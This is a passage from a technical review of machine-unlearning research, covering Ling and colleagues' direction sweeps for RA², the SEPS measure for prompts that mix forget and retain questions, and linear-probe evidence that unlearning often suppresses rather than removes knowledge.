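With $d=4$, $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the new distance is at most 2.5. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU have no such bound because their forget losses contain no term for nearby retained activations. The argument covers one small step made directly in the activations, whereas training changes the weights. Bounding the distance also does not prove that later layers will produce correct answers.

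The best evidence that direction matters is a sweep in which Ling and colleagues varied only the target of the forget update. An angle of 0° means attraction to the anchors and 180° means repulsion from them. At 90°, the target is a random direction perpendicular to the anchors, much like the random vector in RMU. The WMDP column averages biology and cybersecurity accuracy on Zephyr:

| Angle | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU Perturbed | WMDP→MMLU |
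|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| 30° | 29.1 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 33.8 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 57.1 | 55.7 | 28.3 |
| 90° | 28.5 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| 120° | 27.8 | 57.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 |
| 180° | 29.3 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

120° gives the lowest score on dangerous questions and the joint highest on MMLU, but it is among the worst choices for harmless questions near the forgotten field. Ling and colleagues conclude that the updates that separate the two sets most aggressively can look best on broad benchmarks and still damage answers to nearby prompts.

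Part of the difference comes from strength, because attraction at the usual setting also forgets slightly less. A second sweep varied the strength and kept the direction fixed. With attraction a third stronger than usual, WMDP accuracy fell to 28.1, lower than under repulsion. MMLU Perturbed stayed at 54.7, against 24.9 for repulsion, so direction is clearly decisive on that test. But WMDP→MMLU fell to 32.6, only seven points above repulsion, so attraction's large advantage there depends on choosing the strength carefully.

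Weak attraction removed almost nothing. At two thirds of the usual strength, WMDP accuracy was still 49.7. Repulsion worked even at a third of the usual strength, which makes it easier to use, but the forget-adjacent scores had already collapsed at that strength.

The retain term also matters. When Ling and colleagues cut its weight from 260 to 80, MMLU fell by only 1.3 points, but WMDP→MMLU fell from 43.0 to 29.3. Using 512 anchors instead of 5,000 left MMLU unchanged but lowered WMDP→MMLU to 37.7. A developer tuning either setting on MMLU would have had almost no reason to choose the better value.

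These results are evidence against maximising separation when editing a model, but not against choosing directions by their Fisher ratio. In Xie and colleagues' filter, the probe's answers never reach the user, so it doesn't matter if they turn into nonsense. An edited model has to answer the user itself, and a reference model retrained without the forgotten data would usually respond to a forgotten question with fluent text. The edit should therefore go only far enough to remove the fact, and should leave the model giving a sensible response. The Fisher ratio can't determine how far to go or what the new response should be, because it measures only the size of a change.

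The sweep also does not conflict with Wybitul and colleagues' finding that unlearning caused less collateral damage in less entangled models, including on adjacent topics under one method. Wybitul and colleagues separated the topics before unlearning, whereas Ling and colleagues tested separation that the unlearning itself created. Wybitul and colleagues also tested their models on articles about neighbouring subjects without adding forgotten material to the prompt.

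RA² also damages knowledge that should be kept. On the books part of MUSE, it reduced word-for-word memorisation to 12.9, close to the retrained reference's 14.2. But the model's score on knowledge to be kept fell from 66.9 to 56.6, while the retrained reference scored 69.1. The comparison with RMU on that benchmark is uncertain because the paper lists RMU's memorisation score as 17.7 in one table and 45.6 in another.

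Successive unlearning requests also damage the abilities the model should retain. Ling and colleagues divided the biology forget data into four parts and applied RA² to each in turn. After three parts, WMDP biology accuracy was 29.7, about the same as in their ordinary Zephyr runs, but MMLU was 54.3 instead of 56.6. MMLU fell to 53.3 after the fourth part. They report only these two benchmarks for the sequence, so the loss in knowledge close to the forgotten material could be larger.

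### Two questions in one prompt

Users often ask several questions in one prompt. If one concerns a forgotten author and the next a retained one, the model should decline or fail to answer the first and answer the second. Jeung, Yoon and No credit Thaker and colleagues with showing in 2024 that such combined prompts break some unlearning methods on TOFU, including NPO and the ECO filter. The finding shows a flaw in benchmarks as well as in methods, because a benchmark that asks every question separately cannot detect the problem.

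Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, turned the idea into a measure. They put one forget question and one retain question in a prompt, in both orders, and score each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct answer, its similarity to the answer before unlearning, and the verdict of a language model acting as judge. Averaging over the two orders gives one score for retained answers and one for forgotten answers, and

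$$\text{SEPS}=\max\big(\text{score}_{\text{retain}}-\text{score}_{\text{forget}},\,0\big)$$

If retained answers score 0.8 and forgotten ones score 0.3, the SEPS is 0.5. A model that answers everything scores about 0, as does one that refuses everything. Even ideal unlearning would not reach 1 on TOFU, because wrong answers there also overlap with the correct ones.

The table shows five of the ten combinations of methods tested on Llama-2-7B-chat. "Maximum entropy" trains the model to make all tokens equally likely on forget questions. "Refusal with answer preservation" trains it to say it doesn't know, with an extra term that protects retained answers. The utility and forgetting scores come from prompts with a single question, and higher is better for all three measures.

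| Method | Utility, 2 authors | Forgetting, 2 authors | SEPS, 2 authors | Utility, 20 authors | Forgetting, 20 authors | SEPS, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| NPO with further training | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Maximum entropy with further training | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Refusal with further training | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
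| Refusal with answer preservation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Maximum entropy is the best method in the table when each prompt contains one question. When a prompt contains both a forget question and a retain question, the method barely distinguishes them, and the quality of the retained answer drops to that of a forgotten one. The other methods without a fixed reply fail in the same way. Each token of the retained answer depends on the whole prompt, so the forget question's effect on the activations can carry over to that answer.

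Models trained to refuse forget questions fail differently. Jeung and colleagues found that these models answer a forget question more often when another forget question follows it than when it stands alone. They also do badly on the second of two retain questions. That prompt contains nothing to forget, so mixing forget and retain questions cannot be the whole cause. The models have learned to give one correct answer or one refusal per prompt, and they handle any pair of questions poorly. A low SEPS score for these methods therefore partly reflects the unfamiliar format.

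Jeung and colleagues propose training on such prompts. Their mixed-prompt unlearning puts forget and retain questions in the same prompt, with one version using the maximum-entropy loss and another using refusals. They report that it works with up to eight questions in a prompt. Retain matrices could also include mixed prompts. If some of the sampled retained answers come after a forget question, and the loss covers only the retained answer, the harm that a direction does to mixed prompts will be measurable.

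Mixed prompts are harder to handle with a filter in front of an unchanged model, because the filter makes one decision for the whole prompt. If it diverts the prompt, the user doesn't get an answer to the retain question, and if it lets the prompt through, the model answers the forget question too. Averaging over tokens also makes mixed prompts harder to detect. Suppose the probe and the reference differ by 1.0 on the tokens of a forget question and by 0.02 on those of a retain question of the same length. The average is 0.51, so a threshold of 0.6 would catch the forget question alone but miss the pair. Splitting prompts into separate questions first would help with simple lists, but not when the user asks for a comparison of two authors in one sentence.

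### Separable information can still be there

A method can distinguish forget prompts from retain prompts perfectly without removing any knowledge from the model, as a filter does by design. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) separate methods intended to remove knowledge from the weights from those intended only to stop the model from expressing it, even if the knowledge remains. The review classes gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as removal methods, and refusal training, RMU and ULD as suppression methods.

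Ren and colleagues review findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice suppress it instead. Their formal definition of unlearning does not distinguish the two, because it requires only that outputs be as close as possible to those of a retrained model, and perfect suppression would meet that requirement. The difference shows up only when someone looks inside the model or trains it further.

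Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked inside image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. Such a classifier has two parts: many layers that turn an image into features, and a final layer that assigns a class to the features. They froze the features and trained a new final layer, called a linear probe, on images from all classes. If the probe recognises the forgotten class, the features still distinguish it from the others. These are accuracies in per cent for one class of CIFAR-10:

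| Model | Forgotten class, model's own output | Forgotten class, linear probe | Other classes, model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 94.7 |
| Random wrong labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 91.4 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.0 | 67.1 | 92.9 |

After training with random wrong labels, the classifier never predicted the forgotten class, but its features separated that class almost as well as before. The change was mostly in the final layer, whose weights for the class no longer matched the features. Gao and colleagues confirmed that changing this layer is enough to stop the model from predicting the class. When they updated only the final layer and left the features unchanged, the model again scored 0 on the forgotten class and 93.4 per cent on the others.

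The second row of the table is more surprising because the retrained model never saw the forgotten class, yet a probe on its features recognised the class 77 per cent of the time. For one class of the larger CIFAR-100 data set, the probe reached 85.2 per cent on the retrained model and 75.0 per cent on the original. Features learned from other images are good enough to distinguish new ones, so a model that has never seen an aeroplane can still represent aeroplanes differently from cats.

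A high probe score therefore does not prove that unlearning failed. The probe learns the class from labelled examples, so it measures how easily someone could teach the model the class again, which can be easy even if no trace of the original training remains. The score is more informative when compared with that of the retrained reference. By that standard, random wrong labels removed too little on CIFAR-10, with a probe score 15 points above the reference. SCRUB scored close to the reference, and gradient ascent scored 10 points below it.

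Gao and colleagues, by contrast, treat a score below the retrained model's as an improvement. They force the final layer to use the average features of each class, so that unlearning cannot succeed by changing that layer alone. Combined with UNSIR, which uses noise to damage the weights for a class and then repairs the rest, this lowered the probe score to 31.2 per cent, though the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class rose to 12.9 per cent. Erasing features that a model would have learned even without the forgotten data may be worthwhile for dangerous knowledge, which someone might try to teach the model again. For a personal deletion request, it removes more than retraining would, and the model may need the erased features for the retained data.

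The experiment covers image classes, which have labels and one final layer to inspect. Facts about an author have neither, so a similar test on a language model would need probes for many separate facts and a retrained reference model for each comparison. TOFU makes it practical to train these reference models. Its retained and forgotten authors differ only in individual facts, so a probe that tells the two groups apart could be responding to names in the prompt. The test would therefore have to check whether the activations still predict the forgotten birthplace or book title.
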